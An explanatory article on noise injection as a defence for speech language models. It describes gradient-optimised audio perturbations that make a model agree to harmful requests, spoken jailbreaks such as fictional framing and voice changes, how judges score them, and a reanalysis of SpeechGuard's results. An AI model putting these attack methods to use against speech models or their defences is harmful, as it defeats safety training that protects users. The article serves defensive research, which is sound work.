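# Adding random noise to audio as a defence against jailbreaks of speech language models

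## Speech language models, optimised jailbreaks and decibels

A speech language model is a language model that takes audio directly, without a written transcript, and answers in text or speech. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, as they do with text-only chatbots. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give the harmful answer anyway. Audio lets an attacker manipulate the sound as well as the words. The attacker can leave a spoken request as it is and add a faint signal, usually calculated from the model's internals, that a listener barely notices but that makes the model answer instead of refusing. Noise injection is one of the easiest defences to run. The operator adds random noise to every recording before it reaches the model, hoping to disrupt the attacker's signal while keeping the speech intelligible.

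Tests of this defence report the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeed at a given noise level, measured in decibels. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how the model handles sound and who decided what counted as a jailbreak.

### From waveform to answer

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, a five-second question comes to 80,000 numbers. Its transcript might come to a dozen tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model works with. The design that Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, set out as common to the field closes this gap in stages. An audio encoder, a neural network that has already learned from large amounts of speech, turns the samples into a shorter sequence of vectors.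 An adapter then converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses internally for text, often shortening the sequence again. The language model receives the result alongside any written instructions and produces its answer one token at a time:

answer = language model (adapter (encoder (waveform)), written instructions)

A speech language model can be built mostly from existing parts. For *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024), the first study to try noise against these jailbreaks, a team at Amazon took an encoder with 300 million parameters and an existing text model with 3 or 7 billion, froze both, and trained only the layers joining them and a small set of add-on weights.

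In the older arrangement, called a cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text model answers it, and a synthesiser reads the answer out. The text model receives only the transcript, which loses sarcasm, emotion and emphasis and contains the recogniser's mistakes. This also affects security, because a faint signal hidden in the recording can influence the text model only by changing the transcript. In a speech language model, the signal can act on the vectors directly, without altering any recognisable words.

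Some speech language models behave more like cascades than others. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared several of them with cascades built on the same text model and measured how well their answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ultravox scored 0.93 when sorting news stories by topic and 0.75 when classifying sentiment. Qwen2-Audio, which several tests of the noise defence use, scored 0.85 and 0.54 on the same tasks. These tasks did not test refusals, so the results only suggest that a defence measured on one speech language model may not behave the same way on another.

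### How an optimised perturbation comes about

Noise injection mainly targets an attack that relies on gradients. A gradient shows which way to nudge each number in the input and how strongly that nudge would move some chosen feature of the output. Each step in the chain above is a smooth calculation, so someone with a copy of the model can trace the gradient from the first words of the answer back to each of the 80,000 samples. No listener would notice a sample changing from 0.2130 to 0.2131, but tens of thousands of such changes, all pushing the output the same way, can add up to a large effect inside the network.

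Text is harder than audio to optimise with gradients because it is made of discrete tokens. The gradient usually points to a place in the model's vector space where there is no word, so attackers have to use it as a hint, draw up candidate substitutions and try them out. Peri and colleagues describe that kind of search as computationally expensive and apt to generalise poorly. Some speech models, such as SpeechGPT, present a similar obstacle because they convert audio into discrete tokens from a fixed inventory. Most, including Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, keep continuous vectors because discrete tokens lose information, according to *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025). *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice as a trade-off, since continuous representations keep the nuances of speech but give attackers more to exploit.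 Discrete tokens do not rule out gradient-based attacks, however, because attackers have already found ways around the break that tokens cause in the gradient.

The attacker generally starts by picking a target opening for the model's answer, typically an agreement to help with the request. A formula called a loss gives a score that is higher the less likely the model is to produce that opening. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the waveform, shifts the samples very slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The optimised perturbation is the difference between the finished recording and the original.

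The attack targets only the opening of the model's response. The attacker does not need to know or write the harmful answer, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to keep complying. It does not always do so, which matters when scoring attacks.

With white-box access, an attacker can compute gradients through the model, and in that setting the *SpeechGuard* perturbations succeeded on about nine requests in ten. Against a model available only as an online service, an attacker can build the perturbation on another model, but in that study such perturbations seldom transferred.

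### Jailbreaks that need no gradient

Optimised perturbations are one way to jailbreak a model by voice, but probably not the most common one outside laboratories, because talking to a model takes no technical skill. An attacker can instead read a text jailbreak aloud, such as a harmful request placed inside a piece of fiction or among innocent questions. An attacker can also keep the request and change how it sounds, with a different accent or emotion, or with everyday audio processing such as a shift in pitch, a change of speed or some echo. The attacker doesn't optimise these changes against the model. When these changes work, it is because safety training covered some kinds of speech better than others.

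Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, ran several such attacks on ten open models. Harmful requests spoken plainly got a harmful answer 7.1% of the time. Framing the requests as fiction raised that to 37.6%. Trying many voices for each request, and counting a success if any of them worked, gave 45.8%. Trying many kinds of audio processing, scored the same way, gave 22.3%. The last two figures partly reflect the number of attempts, but they are high for attacks without access to the model's internals.

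Chen and colleagues had less success with text jailbreaks read aloud. Five well-known ones succeeded 9.1% of the time on average against speech language models, compared with 42.7% against text models. They attribute this partly to length, since many encoders accept only a limited stretch of audio (30 seconds for the widely used Whisper encoder) and elaborate written jailbreaks exceed it. Some text jailbreaks also consist of strings of symbols that no synthesiser can pronounce. The fictional frames in the later study were rewritten for speech, which may account for much of the difference between the two studies' results.

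These attacks work so differently that a defence can stop one and have no effect on another. Below, "optimised perturbation" means the signal computed to cause a jailbreak, not a persuasive script or a strange voice.

### Decibels

Two ratios describe how loud the added signals are. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, compares the speech with the defender's random noise. The signal-to-perturbation ratio, SPR, compares the speech with the attacker's perturbation. The formula is the same for both:

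SNR = 10 × log10 (speech energy / noise energy)

SPR = 10 × log10 (speech energy / perturbation energy)

Energy here is the sum of the squared sample values over the whole recording. A higher decibel figure means a quieter disturbance, so a defence at 24 dB is louder than one at 60 dB, and an attack at 10 dB is much easier to hear than one at 60 dB.

A difference of d decibels corresponds to an energy ratio of 10^(d/10). Amplitude, the size of the wave, is proportional to the square root of energy, so the corresponding amplitude ratio is 10^(d/20).

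| Ratio | Energy of the disturbance relative to the speech | Amplitude relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 60 dB | one millionth | one thousandth |
| 30 dB | one thousandth | about 1/32 |
| 10 dB | one tenth | about 1/3.2 |

Ordinary 16-bit audio stores each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. If the samples of a spoken question have a typical size of 3,000, a disturbance at 60 dB has a typical size of 3, which is only three times the smallest step the format can record. At 30 dB the typical size is about 95, and at 10 dB it is about 950.

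Both ratios are measured against the same speech, so subtracting the SNR from the SPR gives the level of the noise relative to the perturbation. If an attacker's perturbation has an SPR of 60 dB and the defender adds noise at an SNR of 30 dB, the noise has 30 dB more energy than the perturbation, or a thousand times as much, but only a thousandth of the energy of the speech. The defence is appealing because the noise can be much stronger than the perturbation while remaining much weaker than the speech.

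The added noise is usually white Gaussian noise, in which each sample is drawn independently from a normal distribution and all frequencies have equal power on average. It sounds like a steady hiss. A decibel figure measures the amount of noise but not how much it affects a listener or a model. Two disturbances of equal energy can differ considerably in audibility, and the hiss continues through pauses, when no speech masks it.

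Billa tested at 0 dB, where speech and noise have equal energy, using a babble of other voices rather than hiss. The stronger of two reference cascades, with a Whisper recogniser in front, lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy on tasks that depend only on the words. On two of those tasks, the speech language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points. The models that noise injection is meant to protect may therefore tolerate noise less well than the cascades they replace, though the defence normally uses much less noise than this test did.

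### Who decides that a jailbreak has happened

The jailbreak rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of attacked requests that get a harmful answer. It depends on which requests are counted. Peri and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered safely before any attack, so the attack caused every jailbreak in their figures. Feng and colleagues counted all harmful requests, including a few that some of their models already answered without an attack.

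Some studies instead report a defence success rate, which is the share of attacked requests that get no harmful answer once the defence is on. This rate can overstate how much the defence helps. If an attack works on only 30% of requests, a defence that does nothing has a success rate of 70%. The rate is hard to interpret without the jailbreak rate of the same attack on the undefended model.

A person or a program also has to judge whether each answer is harmful. Human judgement is the accepted standard, but it is slow and expensive. The crudest substitute is string matching. In the version that *JailbreakRadar* (2024) describes, an answer containing a word like "sure" counts as a jailbreak and one containing "sorry" counts as a failed attack. This works especially badly for optimised perturbations, because the attacker has tuned the recording to produce an agreeable opening, which the test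 counts as a success whether or not anything harmful follows. String matching can also miss jailbreaks, since some of the jailbroken answers in *SpeechGuard* open with a proper refusal and then supply the harmful content.

Most recent work therefore uses another language model, a model judge, to assess the answers. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that a GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 92 of 100 answers, while string matching agreed on 62. String matching wrongly flagged more than half of the answers that the experts considered harmless.

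Agreement may not be that high elsewhere. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, report that GPT-4-based judges overestimated attack success by 27% on average in a manual check, often because an answer contained harmful material that had little to do with the question. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, also found that model judges too often called safe answers unsafe. Both results come from text, but they are a reason to treat small differences between jailbreak rates with caution, particularly when two studies used different judges.

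The opposite problem is more serious for a defence that degrades the input, because a model that mishears a harmful request can appear safe. One of the models in *SpeechGuard* was asked about ways to launder money and explained lending money instead. A judge that looks only for harm will pass this answer, even though the model misheard the request rather than refusing it. *AutoJailbreak* (2024) treats such replies as a third outcome, neither jailbreak nor refusal, and notes that evaluations commonly ignore it.

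Peri and colleagues dealt with this by having their judge label every answer for both safety and relevance to the speaker's question, with refusals counted as relevant and changes of subject as irrelevant. They chose the judge's instructions by comparing its labels with their own on 100 answers. Without any attack, SpeechGPT gave safe answers to 61.3% of spoken harmful questions, but answers that were both safe and relevant to only 43.9%. On about 17% of the questions, then, the model looked safe only because its answer was off topic.

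Their jailbreak rate counts only answers that are both unsafe and relevant, so attackers get no credit for harmful gibberish. But it can give the defender too much credit, because the rate falls both when noise restores the model's refusals and when it leaves the model unable to make out the question. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to count relevant refusals or test the model on harmless speech. The harmless-speech test has to check the content of the answers or the word error rate, which is the share of words that a transcription gets wrong. Counting refusals of harmless requests, as Feng and colleagues do, detects a model that has become too cautious, but not one that mishears a request and confidently answers a different question.

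## How added noise disrupts an optimised perturbation

Noise injection takes a few lines of code and leaves the model unchanged. The operator chooses an SNR in advance and then treats every incoming recording in the same way:

1. Measure the root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of the recording, which is the square root of the average squared sample.
2. Multiply it by 10^(−SNR/20) to get σ, the RMS amplitude that the noise should have.
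3. Draw one random number per sample from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
4. Add these numbers to the samples.
5. Run the model once on the noisy recording and return its answer.

Suppose the samples lie between −1 and 1 and the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.05. At an SNR of 30 dB, the noise has an RMS amplitude of 0.05 × 10^(−1.5), or about 0.0016. At 60 dB, it is 0.00005.

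The average energy covers the whole recording, so pauses lower it. If half of a clip is silent, its average energy is half that of the spoken part, and the SNR during speech is 3 dB higher than the chosen value. The operator also has to measure the speech and the attacker's perturbation together, but a perturbation 60 dB below the speech adds only a millionth to the energy.

Peri and colleagues call the procedure time-domain noise flooding because they add the noise to the waveform rather than to a representation of its frequencies. Chen and colleagues call their version Audio Turbulence.

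### Noise as a defence for speech recognisers

The idea of adding noise as a defence comes from speech recognition, where attackers use optimised perturbations to make a recogniser output words that nobody spoke. In an early example, *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018) used noise to detect such attacks on a small network that recognises single spoken commands. They added random noise to a recording and raised the noise's maximum amplitude in steps until the network's output changed. They called the amplitude at that point the flooding score and treated a low score as a sign of an attack.

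Their best detector combined five such scores. It caught 93.5% of 856 attacked recordings, and 91.8% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 71 of the 900 ordinary recordings, or 8%, which would be a serious problem for a service whose users are nearly all harmless. Attacked recordings needed less noise than ordinary ones before the answer changed, so they probably lay closer to the boundary between one answer and another, which may help explain why noise works.

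In *Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system*, Dong, Yan and Wang (2021) used noise to destroy the attack as well as to detect it. In one of their examples, a perturbation made the recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe a sentence about dark suits and greasy wash water as "this is an adversarial example". Adding Gaussian noise completely removed the attacker's phrase from the transcript and restored a slightly garbled version of the speaker's words, "he had redark suvin greacy watch water all year".

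They also tested a network for single commands, using an attack that succeeded 83.8% of the time. Gaussian noise at an intensity setting of 50 cut this to 11.6%, and a setting of 200 cut it to 2.1%. Accuracy on ordinary commands fell from 95.0% to 93.2% at the lower setting and 90.8% at the higher one. They concluded that the right amount of noise depends on the size of the perturbation, which a defender doesn't know in advance.

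In *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022) instead added Gaussian noise to the recording's mel spectrogram, a chart of the energy over time in frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing resolves them. They then used a neural network to turn the chart back into sound. Converting the recording to a mel spectrogram discards detail that speech recognition mostly doesn't need, and perhaps some of the attack with it.

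The comparison method added white noise to the waveform at 15 dB, ran the recogniser on five noisy copies and averaged its letter probabilities. The table gives word error rates for attacks that tried to force a particular transcript. These rates can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert extra words.

| Lowest SPR allowed to the attacker | No defence | Noise on the waveform, five copies | Noise on the mel spectrogram |
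|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11.0% | 15.7% | 16.0% |
| 40 dB | 58.9% | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| 30 dB | 91.4% | 24.9% | 29.2% |
| 20 dB | 102.5% | 72.9% | 54.0% |

Waveform noise almost cancelled the effect of the 40 dB attack, where the noise had about 25 dB more energy than the perturbation. It did much less against the 20 dB attack, where the noise had about 5 dB more energy. The mel version worked better against the 20 dB attack, but it needed the extra network and a recogniser retrained on the resynthesised speech.

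*SpeechGuard* applied the idea to speech language models in a simpler form than the mel study used. It added white noise directly to the waveform and ran the model once, without the spectrogram, resynthesis or averaging.

### Choosing the noise

White Gaussian noise suits a defender who doesn't know which frequencies the perturbation occupies, because it spreads its energy evenly across the frequency range. A defender who did know could disrupt the perturbation more by concentrating the noise on those frequencies. At a fixed SNR, noise confined to a quarter of the range has four times as much energy there as white noise does.

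Rajaratnam and Kalita tested noise in four frequency bands, each 2,000 Hz wide. Noise in the lowest band caught 94.5% of attacks, and 88.3% of the inputs it flagged were attacks. In the highest band, the figures were 91.5% and 82.0%. Unfiltered noise had the best balance of the two measures, by a small margin. The researchers attributed the difference between bands to speech carrying most of its information at low frequencies, and assumed that the attacks were not concentrated in any band.

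Mehlman and colleagues found that the perturbations from their gradient-based attack had more energy at low frequencies, so they shaped their noise to match the average perturbation from 100 recordings. Against an attack limited by total energy, shaped noise did better, with a word error rate of 52.4% compared with 64.0% for white noise (noise spread evenly across frequencies). Against an attack limited by the largest change to any one sample, shaped noise did worse, with a word error rate of 65.6% compared with 25.8% for white noise. Noise fitted to one attack can do badly against another, which is a reason to prefer white noise unless the defender knows which attack to expect.

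The distribution of the random numbers probably matters less. Dong and colleagues found that Gaussian noise stopped more attacks than what they call ordinary random noise at the same setting. At a setting of 50, 11.6% of attacks succeeded against Gaussian noise and 22.0% against ordinary random noise. But the two noises may not be equally loud at the same setting. If 50 is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and the maximum of a uniform noise, the Gaussian noise has three times the energy.

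No published study appears to have tested recorded environmental noise, such as traffic or rain, as a jailbreak defence. Research on speech language models has treated such sounds as a threat. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025) includes them as an interference attack, and its defence is a written instruction telling the model to ignore sounds such as wind, sea waves and crickets.

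Environmental noise might harm speech understanding less than hiss does, since speech models are often trained on recordings with some background noise, as the *SpeechGuard* models were. It might also protect less, because real background sound varies over time and across frequencies and so could leave parts of the perturbation almost untouched. Both points are conjecture and need a direct comparison to test them.

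### Does the noise drown out the perturbation?

Peri and colleagues argue that the encoder copes well with random noise, while the noise can "drown out" the perturbation. Dong and colleagues argue similarly that the perturbation works because it has a particular direction, which the sum of perturbation and noise no longer has. But adding noise leaves the whole perturbation in the recording, and in the simplest mathematical model the perturbation still has its full effect.

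That model is linear, meaning each sample affects the attacker's loss at a fixed rate. The attacker's changes all push the loss the same way, while random noise pushes it up at some samples and down at others, so most of the noise's effects cancel.

A recording can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per sample. The length of a change to the recording is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its samples, which equals the RMS amplitude of the change times √n for a recording of n samples. A perturbation perfectly aligned with the gradient moves the recording along the gradient by its whole length. Random noise of the same length typically moves it only 1/√n as far in that direction. For a five-second clip of 80,000 samples, the aligned perturbation therefore typically moves the recording about 283 times as far along the gradient as the noise does.

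The table applies this to the clip with an RMS amplitude of 0.05.

| Added signal | RMS amplitude | Length | Typical movement along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned perturbation at 60 dB | 0.00005 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Random noise at 60 dB | 0.00005 | 0.014 | 0.00005 |
| Random noise at 30 dB | 0.0016 | 0.45 | 0.0016 |

The 30 dB noise has a thousand times the energy of the perturbation but changes the loss only about a ninth as much. To match the perturbation, it would need 80,000 times the perturbation's energy, or 49 dB more, which means an SNR of about 11 dB. Real perturbations are not perfectly aligned with the gradient. The *SpeechGuard* attack, for example, shifts every sample by the same amount at each step, whatever the size of the gradient there. If the gradient values follow a normal distribution, this lowers the perturbation's advantage over noise of equal energy from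 a factor of 283 to about 226 for a single step, so the comparison changes little.

Research on image classifiers supports the √n factor. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that random noise must be roughly √n times as long as the shortest successful perturbation to change a linear classifier's answer. The same holds for a nonlinear classifier if the boundary between two answers is flat enough, though the theorem permits less curvature as the number of dimensions grows.

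They tested an intermediate case on four image networks, searching for the best perturbation within a randomly chosen set of directions. The average perturbation lengths were within 10% of the prediction, even when the search covered only a hundredth of the dimensions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same scaling for uniform and Gaussian noise, which also suggests that the choice between them matters little.

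Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, related a classifier's error rate on noisy inputs to the distance of its nearest error. Suppose a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Its nearest error then lies 0.23 from the original image. In a small image of 3,072 values, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, so a well-aimed perturbation can be more than twenty times shorter and still cause an error. Most of the image networks they tested came close to the relationship expected for a linear classifier.

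These results concern noise that changes the answer to an ordinary input, whereas a defender wants noise to change the answer to an attacked one. The argument below applies the same geometry in reverse, and it is an inference, not a finding of these papers.

In a linear model, noise much weaker than the attacker's perturbation can undo an attack only if the attacked recording has barely crossed the boundary between refusing and answering. The *SpeechGuard* attack makes this likely because it stops as soon as the model gives a harmful and relevant answer. Each step changes a sample by 0.00001. If samples lie between −1 and 1, a step in a five-second clip has a length of at most 0.0028, so the final recording is at most that far past the boundary. Noise at 30 dB moves it by about 0.0016, enough to reverse a fair number of attacks, but noise at 60 dB moves it by only 0.00005, which should rarely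 be enough.

Closeness to the boundary can't be the whole explanation. If the model were linear, the boundary would be flat, and noise would be as likely to push an attacked recording further across it as to push it back. The recording would then stay across at least half the time, however loud the noise, so the defence could at best halve the jailbreak rate. But in *SpeechGuard* the rate fell from around nine in ten to under one in ten, even with 60 dB noise.

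So the boundary probably bends, or has corners, near the attacked recording. A slight bend would be enough for louder noise to push the recording out. Noise at 30 dB moves the recording a distance of 0.45, nearly all of it parallel to the boundary. If the region of harmful answers is a ball of radius r, a sideways movement of length s brings the recording about s²/(2r) closer to the outside. With a radius of 17, almost every draw of this noise would push out a recording that starts 0.0028 inside the ball. That radius is larger than the length of the speech, which is 14, so the boundary would look almost flat. Noise at 60 dB moves the recording only 0.014, so by the same calculation the bend would have to be sharp, with a radius of about 0.03, barely more than twice the length of the perturbation.

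Evidence from images counts against sharp bends in the boundaries between classes. Two-dimensional slices by Ford and colleagues show boundaries that look nearly straight at the scale of the noise. Fawzi and colleagues found similar results, except where the boundaries of several classes meet.

Corners of that kind seem more plausible for a language model, because it has to choose a whole run of tokens that suit the attacker before it gives a harmful answer, and each choice has its own boundary. If five choices were all nearly tied and noise tipped each one independently, all five would suit the attacker in only 1 draw in 32. Real token choices depend on one another, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how weak noise could defeat most attacks without any single boundary bending sharply.

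There is also a duller possibility: noise may simply make the model refuse or mishear more often, with no special effect on the perturbation.

### What randomized smoothing would guarantee

Peri and colleagues describe noise injection as a simplified version of randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee, which the simplified version lacks.

Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a perturbation this majority vote must withstand. In the case of two possible answers, suppose the classifier gives one of them on a share p of noisy copies, where p is more than one half and the noise has standard deviation σ. No perturbation shorter than R can then change the majority answer, where

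R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A normally distributed value has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean, and for p = 0.99 this is about 2.33. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works internally, so in principle the classifier could be a speech language model combined with a judge that sorts its answers into harmful and harmless.

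For the five-second clip with 30 dB noise, σ is 0.0016. If the model refuses the unattacked request on 99% of noisy copies, the certified radius is 0.0016 × 2.33, or about 0.0037. A perturbation at 60 dB has a length of 0.014, nearly four times the radius, so even full smoothing would not certify the clip against an attack that a listener would barely notice.

Louder noise would widen the radius. With p still at 0.99, the noise in a clip of this length needs about 42 dB more energy than the perturbation, so withstanding a 60 dB attack requires an SNR of about 18 dB. The model would also have to keep refusing 99% of these noisier copies. Keeping the noise at 30 dB and relying on a higher p is not feasible, because the model would have to give a harmful answer on fewer than one noisy copy in a billion billion.

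In Cohen and colleagues' results for images, adding more noise extended the provable protection to larger perturbations but lowered accuracy. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 gave a classifier that was right 67% of the time, and provably right against perturbations of length up to 0.5 on 49% of images. With a standard deviation of 1.0, accuracy fell to 44%, and the classifier was provably right against perturbations of length up to 3 on only 12% of images.

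An attack may still fail on a recording that can't be certified. The certified radius R has to hold for every classifier with the same p, and the worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. Cohen and colleagues also show that smoothing a linear classifier changes none of its predictions, which is the same limit as the one-half argument above. If the boundaries of speech language models curve in a way that favours the defender, noise can defeat perturbations far longer than R. An operator can find this out only by testing attacks, and the results cover only the attacks tested.

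A second gap is that the proof requires the same noise level, σ, for all inputs, whereas noise injection computes σ from each recording, including any perturbation. A faint attack changes σ very little, but a real certificate would still require a fixed σ.

The larger gap is that the certificate applies to a majority vote over many noisy copies, while the defence runs only one. For a perturbation half as long as the certified radius in the example, the model is guaranteed to refuse at least 88% of noisy copies, so the majority answer is safe. A system that runs only one copy could still give a harmful answer up to 12% of the time. For the 60 dB perturbation, the guaranteed share of refusals is practically zero.

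A fuller version of smoothing is feasible for language models, but it takes more computation. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested one on text in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*. They made ten noisy copies of the vectors that represent the user's words and chose each of the first 20 tokens of the answer by a vote across the copies. The model then completed the answer from the original vectors. This smooths the opening of the answer, which an optimised attack depends on, without generating ten full answers.

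At the strongest defence setting for the model Vicuna-13B, the success rate of an optimised text attack fell from 94% to 2%. The rate for an attack that uses another language model to write persuasive prompts fell less, from 84.1% to 30.4%. The model's score on a general instruction-following test dropped from 61.5% to 50.3%.

These are measured rates, not certificates. Ten copies would give only a weak certificate, because the operator has to estimate p from them. Showing with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99 would require the model to refuse all of 299 noisy copies. At the same confidence, ten refusals out of ten show only that p is at least 0.74. One refusal out of one shows that p is at least 0.05, but a certificate covers no perturbation unless p is shown to be above one half.

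## The first test: four speech models at four noise levels

Adding noise to a single copy of the audio gives no formal guarantee of robustness, so an operator has to rely on measured jailbreak rates. *SpeechGuard*, by Peri and colleagues, reported the first such rates for speech language models in May 2024. It is the older of two studies cited in a 2026 survey by Feng and colleagues that add Gaussian noise to neutralise a perturbation. The survey's own experiments tested an input filter and a cautionary instruction as defences, but not noise.

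### Four closely related models

The four *SpeechGuard* models use the same audio encoder. Two combine it with the text model Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters), which Google released in 2022, and the other two with Mistral-7B-Instruct (7 billion), which Mistral AI released in 2023.

Three of the models first learned to transcribe speech from 2,500 hours of recordings, then to answer spoken questions from 160,000 examples, about 150 hours of synthetic speech. The fourth, a Flan-T5 model labelled "direct" below, skipped the transcription stage. One Mistral model, Mistral-FT (for "fine-tuned"), had extra safety training on written requests before its training on audio.

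| Model | Safe and relevant answers to harmful questions | Helpful answers to harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, direct | 97.5% | 26% |
| Flan-T5, two-stage | 97.5% | 42% |
| Mistral | 81.1% | 79% |
| Mistral-FT | 83.9% | 81% |

These figures describe the models before any attack and without added noise. The Flan-T5 models refused almost all harmful questions but were not much use otherwise, while the Mistral models were far more helpful but answered more harmful questions.

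Almost all of this caution came from the team's own training. When the team asked the original text models the harmful questions in writing, Flan-T5-XL answered 2.2% of them safely and Mistral 3.9%. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that they did little work with text models that already had safety training. Commercial speech models usually start from such models, and their refusals may be harder to bypass or may respond differently to noise.

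The four models also share most of their training data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between four models from different developers.

### The requests, the attack and the judge

The team started with 390 harmful questions in thirteen categories, including fraud and physical harm, and kept the 180 that two leading text models both declined to answer. Fifteen speakers of American English read them aloud. The test set has 360 recordings but only 180 different questions, because it includes each question at both 8,000 and 16,000 samples a second.

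For each model, the test counted only recordings that the model had handled safely beforehand. Judging by the percentages in the table, there were about 351 of these for each Flan-T5 model, 292 for Mistral and 302 for Mistral-FT.

The attack ran for at most 100 steps and stopped at the first answer that was both unsafe and relevant. A separate model filtered out gibberish. The team set no limit on the perturbation's loudness because the attacks succeeded while it was still very quiet.

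| Model | Jailbreak rate | Average SPR |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, direct | 93.4% | 62 dB |
| Flan-T5, two-stage | 95.2% | 64 dB |
| Mistral | 96.6% | 68 dB |
| Mistral-FT | 97.0% | 68 dB |

Attacks on the Mistral models succeeded sooner and with quieter perturbations than attacks on the Flan-T5 models. About 80% of the successful attacks on the Mistral models needed fewer than 20 steps, while about 80% of those on the Flan-T5 models needed up to 40.

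Claude 2.1, a language model from Anthropic, judged the answers. Its labels reached an F1 score above 80%. F1 combines the share of relevant cases that the judge finds with the share of its reported cases that are correct. The score is probably a little too high, because the researchers measured it on the same 100 answers they had used to choose the judge's instructions.

### Jailbreak rates under noise

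Peri and colleagues then added white noise to the attacked recordings at four levels. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks for each model.

| Model | No noise | 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, direct | 90.3 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Flan-T5, two-stage | 90.9 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Mistral | 93.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-FT | 93.9 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

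For every model, the quietest noise (60 dB) achieved at least 91% of the largest reduction seen at any level. Noise at 24 dB has about 4,000 times as much energy, yet it lowered the rates by only another 0.7 to 5.6 percentage points. Peri and colleagues say louder noise defends better, which is true of the step from 60 to 48 dB. Above that loudness, only the two-stage Flan-T5 model improved, and its rate went back up at 24 dB.

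The direct Flan-T5 model had no jailbreaks at 48 dB and below, but it was also the least helpful model before noise was added, and the team did not measure its helpfulness with noise. The noise could have restored its refusals, or it could have made speech harder to follow for a model that already followed it poorly.

The jailbreak rates without noise are 2.8 to 4.3 points lower here than in the paper's separate table of attack results. The paper does not explain the difference, but it may arise because this test used only some of the recordings. The direct model's 5.0% can't have come from the full set of 351, where 17 jailbreaks would be 4.8% and 18 would be 5.1%. For the two-stage Flan-T5 model, the smallest number of recordings that fits the rates at all four noise levels is 160, with 13, 7, 1 and 4 jailbreaks. That is 90.9% of 176, which is about half of 351.

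The other rows fit the same pattern. The team may have tested the defence on about half of the recordings, perhaps those at one sampling rate, and counted jailbreaks under noise only among recordings where the attack had already worked. This is an inference from rounded percentages, and nothing in the paper confirms it.

If it is right, the defence did slightly better than the table implies. The two-stage model's 8.1% would become 7.4% of all the recordings under attack. The small percentages would also come from very few cases. The rise from 0.6% at 30 dB to 2.5% at 24 dB would be from one jailbreak to four. If the two noise levels were equally effective, five jailbreaks would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. Zero jailbreaks in 159 recordings would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%.

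So the data can't be used to rank 48, 30 and 24 dB, but they show a very large difference between no noise and any of the four levels.

### Why such faint noise was enough

On average, the perturbations were even fainter than the noise. Their average SPRs were 62 to 68 dB, so the 60 dB noise had about 1.6 to 6.3 times their energy. Some individual attacks were louder than the noise. The paper's five printed examples range from 55 to 73 dB, and a perturbation at 55 dB has about three times the energy of 60 dB noise.

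Random noise changes the attacker's loss so little that an energy advantage of this size would not have much effect by itself. The stopping rule probably matters more, because it left each perturbation with almost no margin.

Another of the team's experiments supports the idea that these perturbations were fragile. The researchers added perturbations that had worked on one recording to recordings of other questions, and counted a recording as jailbroken if any of ten attempts succeeded. The jailbreak rate was only 5.1% for the two Flan-T5 models, 8.2% for Mistral and 7.9% for Mistral-FT. The team had to cut or repeat the perturbations to match the new lengths, which may account for part of the failure. But the result suggests that a perturbation depended heavily on the exact recording the attacker computed it for.

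A useful further test would have run the search for about twenty more steps after the first success. If jailbreaks then survived 60 dB noise much more often, the stopping rule would explain most of the defence's success. Peri and colleagues did not try this, but they found that an attacker who allows for the noise in advance can overcome it fairly often with a much louder perturbation. The rates in the table are for attackers who know nothing about the defence and stop as soon as a jailbreak works.

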